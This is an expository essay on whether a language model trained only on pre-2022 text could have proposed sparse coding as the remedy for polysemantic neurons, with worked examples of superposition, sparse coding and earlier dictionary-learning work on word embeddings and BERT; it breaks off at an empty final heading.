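# Would a language model limited to pre-2022 literature have proposed sparse coding for polysemantic neurons?

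## Polysemantic neurons, sparse coding and the retrodiction question

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common, and they hinder mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes by examining its parts. Since 2022, researchers in this field have relied heavily on sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe a network's internal state with a large set of learned elements, few of them active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) calls the usual version, the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool of the field.

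Neuroscientists developed sparse coding in the 1990s to model the visual cortex, long before researchers applied it to polysemantic neurons. By the end of 2021, the published literature described both the neurons and the method. Would a language model trained only on text from before 2022 have proposed sparse coding if given the problem of polysemantic neurons?

### Neurons, features and directions

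A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, called its activation, for a given input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a passage is in Korean. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions without insisting on any of them. Most work in the area assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network learns for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman"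 gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

Take a layer with only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. Suppose the network represents "cat" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "car" by (0.8, −0.6), two directions at right angles. An image with a cat at strength 2 and a car at strength 1 then produces

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

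Anyone who knows the directions can recover the strengths by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for the cat and 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 for the car. The first neuron's activation rises for both cats and cars, so someone watching only that neuron may wonder what the two have in common.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Real networks contain polysemantic neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. This neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until the neuron fires strongly, produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate cases, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a shape common to all three. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards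 Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to understand a network neuron by neuron. That approach is attractive because the connections between neurons can make sense on their own. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Researchers can see this from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron drives another. But a weight is only this easy to interpret if both neurons it connects stand for one thing each. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection covers 25 possible relations, which can't be considered separately.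 Elhage and colleagues are also concerned about safety. They want to list every feature in a network as a step towards showing that it does not contain certain harmful mechanisms, and a list of neurons can't serve this purpose if each neuron mixes several features.

### What superposition adds

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. Under superposition, the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, so it has to use overlapping directions.

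In the two-neuron layer, the directions for "cat" and "car" are already at right angles, which leaves no room for a third direction at right angles to both. A direction for "text" must therefore point partly towards or partly away from at least one of them. If that direction is (0, 1), an image containing only text gives the activations (0, 1), and the calculation that recovers the cat returns 0.8, although there is no cat. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

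In a realistic layer the damage can be much smaller. A space of *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Each false reading can therefore be slight, and the nonlinear step that follows in most networks can filter slight readings out. Interference is also less frequent when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training very small networks on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually present represented only the two most important. When the features were sparse, the network represented more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles.

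That shows superposition can arise in training, but not how much of the polysemanticity in large networks is due to it. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Before text was added, the cat-and-car layer had two dimensions for two features, so it had no superposition, yet both neurons responded to both features because the feature directions did not line up with the axes.

Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which a language model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present in the text at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the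 model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Because this neuron's output is identical for A and B, no analysis of its activations could distinguish them.

The distinction matters here because sparse coding addresses superposition in particular. A report that neurons respond to unrelated things is not enough to suggest it. Either the model or the person writing the prompt also has to supply the diagnosis that there are more features than neurons and that few features are active at once.

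The term "polysemantic neuron" can also be confused with polysemy, the linguistic term for a word's having several senses. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied the word "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings its separate senses would have had, described the senses as lying in "linear superposition", and used sparse coding to recover them. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, is a unit with several triggers, whether or not its network processes language. Still, the two problems have a similar structure, and sparse coding had been applied to the first in print six years before 2022.

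### Sparse coding

Sparse coding describes each data point as a combination of a few elements from a larger set, called the dictionary, and learns both the dictionary and the combinations from the data. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more elements than the data have dimensions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the method in the 1990s in work on vision. Given small patches of natural photographs, it learned elements resembling short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Neuroscientists generally treat the neurons as the sparse code and the image as the data being encoded. Interpretability researchers reverse this, as Elhage and colleagues remark, by treating the neurons' activations as the data and the hidden features as the sparse code. After this reversal, the match is close, and Bricken and colleagues describe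 their problem as "mathematically identical" to dictionary learning, the computer science name for sparse coding.

### The question, stated exactly

A retrodiction test checks whether a model restricted to knowledge from before some date, the cutoff, can produce an idea that people published after it, the target. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported an ambitious version proposed by Demis Hassabis, which would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity. Because the examiner already knows the answer, there is no need to wait years to find out whether a proposal was good. However, the model may also have had access to the answer, a problem called leakage, through later text in its training data or a prompt that gives too much away.

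The cutoff here is the end of 2021. The model has the literature in every field up to then, including work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, the paper on word senses, and the 2020 account of neuron 4e:55. It does not have *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared in September 2022, or anything that followed from it.

The examiner tells the model that single neurons in a trained network respond to several unrelated things, that this prevents researchers from interpreting the network, and that activations are available in any quantity. The examiner then asks for a way to find the features, leaving the words "sparse", "dictionary" and "overcomplete" out of the prompt. It is harder to decide whether to include "superposition". Olah and colleagues used the term in March 2020, so including it reveals nothing from after the cutoff, but it also gives the model much of the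 reasoning it would otherwise have to do itself.

To count as having proposed sparse coding, the model would have to suggest learning a set of directions from recorded activations and treating them as candidate features. There would have to be more directions than neurons, and a few of them would have to account for each activation vector. The model would not have to propose the sparse autoencoder, which is one of several ways to compute the directions. Principal component analysis, the standard technique for finding the main directions in data, would not count because it never returns more directions than the data has dimensions. Training networks in which polysemantic neurons do not form would not count either. It is a respectable proposal, which Elhage and colleagues discussed in 2022 alongside sparse coding, but it is a different idea.

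### Recalling, recognising and inventing

A model could arrive at the right answer in ways that deserve very different amounts of credit.

If a paper before 2022 had already applied sparse coding to the inside of a network, the model could propose the idea just by recalling that paper. Arora and colleagues came close by applying sparse coding to word embeddings, which are learned representations but not the activations of hidden neurons.

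The model might recognise that a method from one field fits a problem in another, even if no paper had made the connection. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts a well-known precedent from outside AI. In 1986, Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by combining separate findings about blood viscosity from the literature on each. No earlier publication had linked the two directly.

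If a model limited to pre-2022 literature proposed sparse coding, nobody could tell whether it had invented the method or recalled it. Sparse coding had been in the literature for about 25 years by 2022, so a model that had read everything would have read about it many times. A test of invention would require a corpus with all descriptions of the method removed. King regards the broader problem, getting a machine to invent concepts that its designers did not specify, as unsolved.

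So recognition is the interesting possibility, and recall is the thing most likely to be mistaken for it. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests how hard the two can be to tell apart. The experimenters showed a model with 20 billion parameters five scientific episodes, three historical and two constructed, and asked which of two rival explanations (dark energy or grey dust, for instance) reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the experimenters replaced every name but kept the statistics, the figure fell to 48%, no better than chance.

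They conclude that the model behaved as though it were recalling, and on the whole that seems right, though the results for individual episodes are mixed. The model got the relativity episode right every time, disguised or not. The constructed episodes presumably had no history to remember, yet its accuracy on them still fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed, so names must help in some way other than prompting memory of the event. The test covered only five episodes and one fairly small model, so it cannot settle much. Choosing between two candidates is also much easier than proposing a method from nothing.

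### Why this case

Relativity is an awkward test of retrodiction because the leap was enormous and the story is so famous that traces of it are hard to keep out of training data. Applying sparse coding to polysemantic neurons was a smaller step. The method was old and thoroughly documented, the problem was recent, and connecting them required no new instrument or discovery. The connection can also be dated approximately, though there was some earlier work in the same direction. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that sparse coding was probably the most natural mathematical formulation of the problem.

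Yet sparse coding was not the first remedy to occur to people who knew the problem well. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested "unfolding" a network into pure features, or training networks without polysemantic neurons. They pointed to the related literature on disentangled representations, which mostly concerns generative models with a small number of known factors. They had presented their ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience, and the neuroscientists they thank for comments and support include Bruno Olshausen, who helped develop sparse coding.

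## Theory: why sparse coding fits the problem

### A puzzle about the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding to explain the measured responses of simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process images. Each simple cell responds to a small region of the visual field (localised), responds best to edges or bars at a particular angle (oriented), and is selective for structure of a certain size (bandpass). By the mid-1990s physiologists had described these properties reasonably well, but it was less clear why cells should have them.

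The neuroscientist Horace Barlow is associated with the idea that simple cells describe natural scenes efficiently. If so, an algorithm that learns an efficient description of photographs should produce elements that look like simple cells. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (June 1996), Olshausen and Field reviewed attempts to show this and found that none had produced a complete set of elements with all three properties. When they ran principal component analysis on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, most of the 64 components spread across the whole patch and resembled no known cell. The method learns only from correlations between pairs of pixels, but a line or an edge is a relation among at least three points.

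Their alternative rested on a conjecture about images, that a few descriptors from a large set are enough for any one image, though different images need different descriptors. They modelled each image patch *I* as a weighted sum of elements φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The elements are the same for every patch, while the weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on change from patch to patch. They then looked for the elements and weights that minimise a cost. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

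E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a charge for using the elements. The number λ sets how much error is worth accepting to save on that charge. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |a|, log(1 + a²) and −exp(−a²), with similar results. All three favour concentrated activity. With |a|, for instance, the weights (1, 0) cost 1, while the equally long (0.71, 0.71) cost 1.42.

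Statistically, penalizing |a| amounts to assuming in advance that weights follow an exponential distribution, with most values close to zero. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) credits this interpretation to George Harpur.

The elements and the weights are both unknown and are multiplied together, so solving for both at once is awkward. Olshausen and Field instead held the elements fixed while they found the best weights for each patch, then adjusted the elements slightly to reduce the average remaining error over many patches, and repeated the two steps. They also controlled the length of each element, because otherwise the algorithm could double each element's length and halve the weights, which would lower the penalty on the weights without improving the description.

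For the main experiment they cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They started 192 elements at random values and trained them on about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the elements became localised and oriented, and they covered a range of sizes. The match to real cells was good but not exact, as the elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

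A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to neural networks. Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding together a few hidden components, then tested whether the algorithm could recover the components from the images alone. It succeeded when the components were single pixels, gratings, or short, overlapping striped patterns. Recovering overlapping components from their mixtures is very close to the problem of finding features in superposition.

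The main experiment was less close in one respect, because it used 192 elements for patches of 256 pixels, so its dictionary was not overcomplete by a simple count. But the algorithm allowed for larger dictionaries, and Olshausen and Field (1997) gave that case particular attention in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. They pointed out that when elements overlap, the sparsity penalty causes the algorithm to use only those needed for a given input, so the weights are no longer a simple linear function of the image.

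### The same equation for a layer of neurons

Take a layer of *m* neurons and call the list of their activations x. Suppose the network represents *n* features, that each has a direction, and that the directions add up in proportion to how strongly each feature is present. Put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, which then has *m* rows and *n* columns, and put the strengths in a list a. Then

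x = Da + noise,

where the noise is whatever the features leave out. Researchers can record x as often as they like, but they know neither D nor a. If features are rare, most entries of a are zero on any given input. One way to look for both is to minimise

Σ (x − Da)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

over D and over the strengths for every recorded input. This is Olshausen and Field's cost with activations in place of pixels. Elhage and colleagues write the problem in an equivalent form, stacking the recorded activations into one large matrix and looking for a sparse matrix and a dictionary to account for it.

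Sparse coding applies to polysemantic neurons with little adjustment, but the sign of the weights matters. Olshausen and Field allow negative weights, whereas it's natural to think of a feature as absent or present to some degree, with a strength that is never negative.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features, at 120 degrees to one another:

- cat: (1, 0)
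- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- text: (−0.5, −0.87)

Elhage and colleagues' analysis suggests that this arrangement is best when three features are equally important and equally rare. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for cars and text, and the second's rises for cars and falls for text.

Principal component analysis can't recover the features. It returns at most two directions, because the data have two dimensions, and those directions are perpendicular, while no two of these features are. If one feature is present at a time, at equal strength and equally often, the activations also vary by the same amount in every direction. Every perpendicular pair then fits the data equally well, whether or not it includes a feature.

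Suppose somebody knows the three directions, and the network's input contains a car at strength 2. The activations are (−1, 1.73). The strengths (0, 2, 0) for cat, car and text produce these activations, but so do (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5), because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to each strength changes nothing. In general, the strengths that produce these activations are (t, 2 + t, t) for any number t. If strengths can't be negative, t is at least 0. The strengths add up to 2 + 3t, which is smallest when t = 0, and that gives a car at strength 2 and nothing else.

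The choice of what to minimise determines which of the many solutions is picked. The usual choice is the sum of squares, which here gives roughly (−0.67, 1.33, −0.67). This solution spreads the car over all three features, because squaring penalises one large number more than several small ones.

Ruling out negative strengths matters when two features are present. A cat and a car, each at strength 1, produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). The non-negative code with the smallest sum is (1, 1, 0), which is correct. If negative strengths were allowed, text at −1 would produce the same activations with a sum of absolute strengths of 1 rather than 2, so the method would return that code instead.

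The method fails when all three features are present. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce exactly the same activations as strengths of 2, 1 and 0, so no analysis of the activations alone could tell the two cases apart, and the method returns the second set. The method gets the right answer only because features are usually absent.

### Finding the directions too

In practice the feature directions are unknown, so the method has to learn them too. The same example shows why sparsity helps. Suppose again that one feature is present at a time, at strength 1. With the true dictionary, each input needs one element at strength 1. If you turn all three elements by 30 degrees, they can still reproduce every input perfectly, but each input now needs two elements, with strengths that add up to about 1.73. At 60 degrees the strengths add up to 2. Turning the elements back towards the true features lowers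 this sum, so an algorithm that penalizes the sum can tell which way to adjust them at each step. It couldn't tell from reconstruction error alone, since that error is zero at every angle.

Even a perfect dictionary doesn't label its features. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes the recovery as unique only up to the order of the features. Someone still has to look at the inputs that activate, say, the second element to learn that it stands for cars.

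### How many neurons are enough?

One might worry that *m* numbers can never determine *n* strengths when *n* is larger. In general they can't, but they can if few of the strengths are non-zero. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse data from a small number of measurements, gives the condition. If at most *k* of *n* features are active at once, recovery requires

m = Ω(k log(n/k)),

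which means that *m* must be at least some constant times k log(n/k).

If 10 of 10,000 features are active, k log(n/k) is 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69, ignoring the constant, so a layer of 512 neurons is more than large enough. With 100 active features the figure is about 460, which is close to the layer's limit, and with 1,000 it is about 2,300, far above it. The total number of features matters much less, since raising it to a million with 10 still active only increases the figure from 69 to 115. Because these figures omit the constant, they show how the requirement grows but are not exact thresholds.

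Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011) proved in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* that recovering k active features out of n takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) linear measurements, even if the measurements are chosen at random. Schemes that achieve this were already known. The limit concerns information, so more computing power would not help, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out. Intuitively, the measurements have to identify which features are active. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose k = 10 features from n = 10,000, and the logarithm of that number is roughly k log(n/k).

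Elhage and colleagues use the bound to set an upper limit on how much superposition a network can have. In a network, adding features also increases *k*, the number active at once. If every feature is active on 1% of inputs, the bound allows about 22 features per neuron, again ignoring the constant. At 0.1% it allows about 145, and at 10% only about 4. For a fixed activation rate, the maximum number of features therefore grows in proportion to the number of neurons. This limit is much lower than the exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions might suggest, but it is still more than one feature per neuron.

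The theory doesn't guarantee that sparse coding will work on a real network. Compressed sensing assumes that whoever does the decoding knows D, and often that they could choose it. In a network, training produces D, and nobody knows what it is. The condition can show that decoding might be possible, but learning the right dictionary is a further problem.

### The bias of the L1 penalty

Ideally, the method would penalize the number of active features, whatever their strengths. But finding the best combination could mean searching an enormous number of them, such as the 3 × 10³³ above. Penalizing the sum of the strengths' absolute values instead, known as an L1 penalty, makes the strengths much easier to find but gives slightly wrong answers.

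Take a single feature whose true strength is 2, and set λ to 1. The method minimises

(a − 2)² + |a|.

For positive a, the slope of this expression is 2(a − 2) + 1, which is zero at a = 1.5. The method's estimate is therefore 1.5, because the last half unit of strength adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The estimate would be zero for any true strength below 0.5. A penalty on the feature's presence alone would give 2, since it is the same at every strength except zero.

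The bias depends on the penalty. If the true strength is 10, the L1 penalty still lowers the estimate by 0.5, while log(1 + a²), one of Olshausen and Field's other choices, lowers it by only about 0.1. Anyone proposing the method could easily miss this, and it would be unfair to hold it against them. In this example, the penalty makes the estimated strength inaccurate, but the method still selects the right feature.

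### Neurons on the other side of the equation

In these terms, the reversal that Elhage and colleagues remark on looks like this:

| | Visual cortex | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Data, x | pixels of an image | activations of neurons |
| Dictionary, D | image elements | directions of features |
| Sparse code, a | activity of neurons | strengths of features |

The reversal doesn't change the mathematics, but it could well stop someone from making the connection. A reader who meets sparse coding in neuroscience learns it as a theory of how neurons behave, or should behave. If told that the neurons in an artificial network respond to too many things, this reader might well suggest training the network so that fewer are active at once, as in the cortex. That idea is sensible and draws on sparse coding, but it changes the network instead of decoding it. To use sparse coding for decoding,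 the reader has to treat the neurons as data, much as Olshausen and Field treated pixels, rather than as the code. This would be easier for a reader who knew the method from signal processing, where the data can be almost anything.

### What a proposer has to assume

Writing x = Da with a sparse a and a wide D takes three premises.

One assumption behind sparse coding is that features are directions whose contributions add up. Klindt and colleagues trace a formal version of this idea to Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 defined a superposed representation as one in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. They also tested the idea on a vision network, using pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the network's responses to the first two pictures was close to its response to the third. The effect was statistically significant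 across ten such examples, and it did not appear when they added the pixels instead. This test dates from 2025, but the arithmetic of word embeddings had suggested the same thing long before the cutoff.

The proposer also has to assume that there are more features than neurons. This is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to arrive at, because polysemantic neurons have a simpler explanation, which is that the features may not line up with the neurons. That can happen even in a layer with two features and two neurons, and it does not call for an overcomplete dictionary. One argument for the stronger claim is how much information networks hold. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have information about people as little known as several of the paper's authors, who presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).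 It is hard to see how a network could have a separate neuron for every such person. This argument does not depend on research done after 2021.

The same example supports the remaining premise, that each feature is rarely active. The 1996 papers would help here, since Olshausen and Field had to make the same conjecture about images. Someone who remembered their reasons for expecting sparsity, and not just the name of the method, could apply them to a network almost unchanged.

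### Other methods available before 2022

A proposer who missed one of these premises would probably end up with a different method.

Principal component analysis assumes only that directions matter. Independent component analysis comes closer to fitting the problem because it looks for directions along which the data are as statistically independent as possible, uses more than pairwise correlations, and doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular. In its standard form, however, it returns no more directions than there are neurons. In the three-feature example, it would return two directions, and the third feature would appear as a mixture of them.

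Independent component analysis also has overcomplete versions. In the late 1990s, Lewicki and Sejnowski derived an algorithm in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* that infers an overcomplete dictionary by treating it as a probabilistic model of the data. This is nearly the same as sparse coding. A language model that proposed independent component analysis with more components than neurons, few of them active at once, would have proposed sparse coding under another name.

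Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two non-negative tables. It is easy to apply to the many networks whose activations are never negative. But its elements can only raise a neuron's activation, so it cannot represent a feature like "car" in the example, which lowers the first neuron's activation while raising the second's. People also tend to use it with fewer elements than dimensions, to summarise data. Adding a sparsity penalty brings it close to sparse coding, and there was evidence before 2022 that this made the results easier to interpret. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study of word vectors in which a non-negative sparse method scored 92% on a human-judged test of interpretability, against 46% for singular value decomposition, the standard calculation behind principal component analysis.

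Work on disentangled representations has a different goal, which is to train a generative model so that each axis of its internal representation controls one factor, such as lighting or rotation. This is little help to someone who wants to know what an existing network represents. Elhage and colleagues also point out that these models often assume the internal representation follows a bell-shaped distribution. A sum of many rare features has roughly that distribution, while a single rare feature does not, so the assumption may push some of these models towards superposition.

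Training for sparser neurons is the most serious alternative to sparse coding. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden neurons' activations, but the networks then performed worse, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. They suggest that other architectures might lose less performance, such as mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for each input. Someone who could train networks from scratch might reasonably prefer this approach. Sparse coding doesn't change the network, so performance doesn't suffer, but the researcher has to guess how many features to look for.

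### From a good fit to a proposal

Sparse coding fits the problem closely, but the connection can seem obvious largely because of hindsight. Most of the difficulty is in getting from "this neuron responds to cats and cars" to x = Da, where D has more columns than rows and a is mostly zeros. Given that equation, a student of signal processing could name the method. Olshausen, in his *Biographical Sketch*, describes sparse coding as central to much of image and signal processing. But a model would have read about many other methods too, and a prompt about uninterpretable neurons doesn't single out sparse coding.

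The wording of the prompt might lead a language model to sparse coding by accident. The first equation in the 1996 *Nature* paper describes an image as a "linear superposition" of elements. If the examiner uses the word "superposition", the model could find the right literature through that shared word, without having worked out that the two problems have the same structure.

The mathematics therefore shows that a reader with the right premises could have linked sparse coding to polysemantic neurons using methods already published. It provides much less evidence about how likely any particular reader was to do so.

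## The written record before 2022

By the end of 2021, published papers showed how to apply sparse coding to a neural network. Researchers had been using it to decompose word embeddings since at least 2015. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), by Yun, Chen and colleagues including Bruno Olshausen, applied it to the hidden activations of BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018.

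A model with this cutoff could therefore have drawn most of the answer from its training data, but none of these papers proposes the method for polysemantic neurons. The researchers who wrote about polysemantic neurons suggested other remedies, even though one of them had used sparse dictionaries himself.

### Word embeddings, 2015 to 2019

Word embeddings pose a problem much like that of polysemantic neurons. An embedding typically gives each word about 300 numbers, and the words with the highest values for any one number usually have no common theme.

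In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted these dense vectors into longer ones that consist mostly of zeros. Sorting the vocabulary by a single dimension works much better with the new vectors. Chang, Chi and colleagues, who built on the idea in *xSense* (2018), reported that words with large values in the same dimension often have related meanings. Arora and colleagues also name the 2015 paper as an inspiration, because it had shown that sparse versions of embeddings were useful in many language tasks.

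Arora and colleagues came to sparse coding from a theory about word senses. In their model of how text arises, a word's embedding is roughly an average of the vectors for its senses, weighted by how often the word is used in each sense. If "tie" referred to clothing in three quarters of its uses and to a drawn match in the rest, its embedding would be about 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the match vector.

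They tested this by creating ambiguous words. They chose pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout the corpus, and trained new embeddings. With ten pairs, the invented words' embeddings in GloVe, a common type of embedding, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted directions, where 1 is a perfect match. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77.

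As with three features in two neurons, the sum alone isn't enough to identify its parts. Arora and colleagues solved this by making words share elements, so that the clothing sense of "tie" would use the same element as "shoe" and "jacket". They looked for a set of elements that could build every word from just a few of its members, and remarked that this is "just *sparse coding*", citing Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper on overcomplete dictionaries.

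Their embeddings had 300 dimensions and were trained on a copy of Wikipedia with 3 billion tokens. They used k-SVD, a standard dictionary learning algorithm, and allowed each word at most five elements. The dictionary had about 2,000 elements, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. They settled on that number by running the algorithm repeatedly from different random starting points. Many of the same elements appeared in different runs, and merging the duplicates left a dictionary of about the same size.

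For "tie", the algorithm returned five elements. The words nearest to the first were "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat". Two others concerned sport, one near words about league seasons and the other near words about goalless draws. A fourth was near "wires" and "cables". Arora and colleagues count the fifth, which was near "soprano" and "baritone", as a mistake, and report that the last one or two elements are often wrong. About 100 of the 2,000 elements seemed to have no meaning.

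They measured performance with a test they called a police lineup. The algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers performed similarly.

### Autoencoders and other networks

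The sparse autoencoder, now the usual tool for finding features, was also in print. Anant Subramanian and colleagues used one on word embeddings in 2017 and called their method SPINE. Chang and colleagues adopted a similar design, which first computes

z = f(Wv + b)

from a word's embedding v, where z has many more entries than v and f limits each entry to between 0 and 1. A second set of weights then reconstructs v from z. Training penalises the reconstruction error. It also adds a charge of z(1 − z) for each entry, which is largest at 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, so it pushes entries towards being fully on or fully off.

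Chang and colleagues recognised that this was close to what Arora and colleagues had done. Each hidden unit's outgoing weights form a direction in the embedding space, and Chang and colleagues equated these directions with the elements of a sparse coding dictionary. They also cited a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey that had connected a type of sparse autoencoder to algorithms for recovering sparse data. A reader of these papers would have known that a small network could replace the slower search for sparse codes.

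*xSense* also comes close to stating both the problem in this retrodiction test and its solution, but for the dimensions of word embeddings instead of neurons. The paper is about generating dictionary definitions of words in context, but Chang and colleagues began by listing what makes embeddings hard to interpret, including that a single vector mixes a word's meanings and that nobody can tell what high or low values in a given dimension mean. They credited Faruqui, Subramanian and their colleagues with addressing both problems by moving to a sparse space, where different senses occupy different dimensions.

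Embeddings are still a special case, since each word has the same vector in every sentence. Gabriel Goh's 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* had gone beyond words, using a sparse dictionary to break up the vector in which a network summarises a whole input, such as a picture of a face. That vector comes from inside the network, but only from the one point where the network compresses its information about the input.

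In *Word Embedding Visualization via Dictionary Learning* (2019), Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Olshausen described a word embedding as a sparse combination of "word factors" with elementary meanings. Yun and colleagues illustrate this by writing "apple" as a weighted sum. The factor for mobile phones and IT has a weight of 0.22, and the one for fruit has 0.16. Factors for organisms and desserts have smaller weights, and an unnamed remainder accounts for 0.42.

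Chen and Olshausen were also authors of the BERT paper, which extended the same idea from fixed embeddings to the activations inside a network.

### A sparse dictionary for BERT

BERT is a transformer, the type of network that most current language models use. It starts with one embedding per token and revises it layer by layer using the surrounding text, so the vector for "left" in "he left the room" gradually diverges from the one in "his left hand". Yun and colleagues called these vectors contextualized word embeddings. They hypothesised that each one was also a sparse sum of elements they named transformer factors, and their subtitle describes the embedding as "a linear superposition" of these factors.

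They were responding to the limits of probing, then a common way to study language models. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict something they have labels for, such as parts of speech. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but a probe can't reveal a pattern that nobody thought to label. Dictionary learning might reveal such patterns because it needs no labels.

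Their equation is x = Da + noise in other letters, and it doesn't allow negative strengths.

The network was the 12-layer version of BERT, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector after the sixth layer is the running total up to that point. Yun and colleagues reasoned that one dictionary could therefore serve all the layers. But the blogger credwood, who adapted their code for other models, reports in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that it collected activations from every other layer.

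Yun and colleagues alternated between finding the strengths and adjusting the dictionary, as in Olshausen and Field's algorithm, with an L1 penalty on the strengths. They also gave less weight to common words such as "the", which would otherwise have dominated the dictionary. They tried penalties between 0.03 and 3 and settled on 0.27. Training ran for 200,000 steps on batches of 200 vectors, or 40 million vectors in all, and took about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

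The whole experiment used a well-known model and hardware that a student could have owned, so neither cost nor equipment prevented researchers from using sparse coding on a network.

### The factor for "left"

Yun and colleagues interpreted each factor by looking at the words that activated it most strongly, in context. Before BERT's first layer, factor 30 responded to "left" in any sense, including a left hand, the left wing of a political party and a left halfback. After two layers, most of the strongest examples used "left" as a verb, and by the fourth layer all of them did.

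To measure this, they took sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, a collection of English text in which people have marked each word's part of speech. They trained a classifier to decide whether each "left" was a verb, using only the strength of factor 30 at layer 4. When the classifier labeled a "left" as a verb, it was right 97.2% of the time, and it found 95.8% of the verbs. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called the F1 score, was 96.5. BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagging program scored 94.1.

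A single number did strikingly well, given that dictionary learning had found the factor without any labels, but the comparison makes the method look better than it should. The margin over BERT is only 0.2 points, and the test covers one word, which seems to have been chosen because a factor for it had already been found. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples of "left" specifically, while the other two systems appear to have been general taggers. Comparing the factor with the best of BERT's 768 original dimensions would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much the dictionary added.

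The factor's label may also be too narrow. Yun and colleagues describe it as "leaving, exiting", but their longer list of examples includes a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed, and neither example involves exiting. The factor seems to follow the verb in general, which is what the test measured.

### Beyond single words

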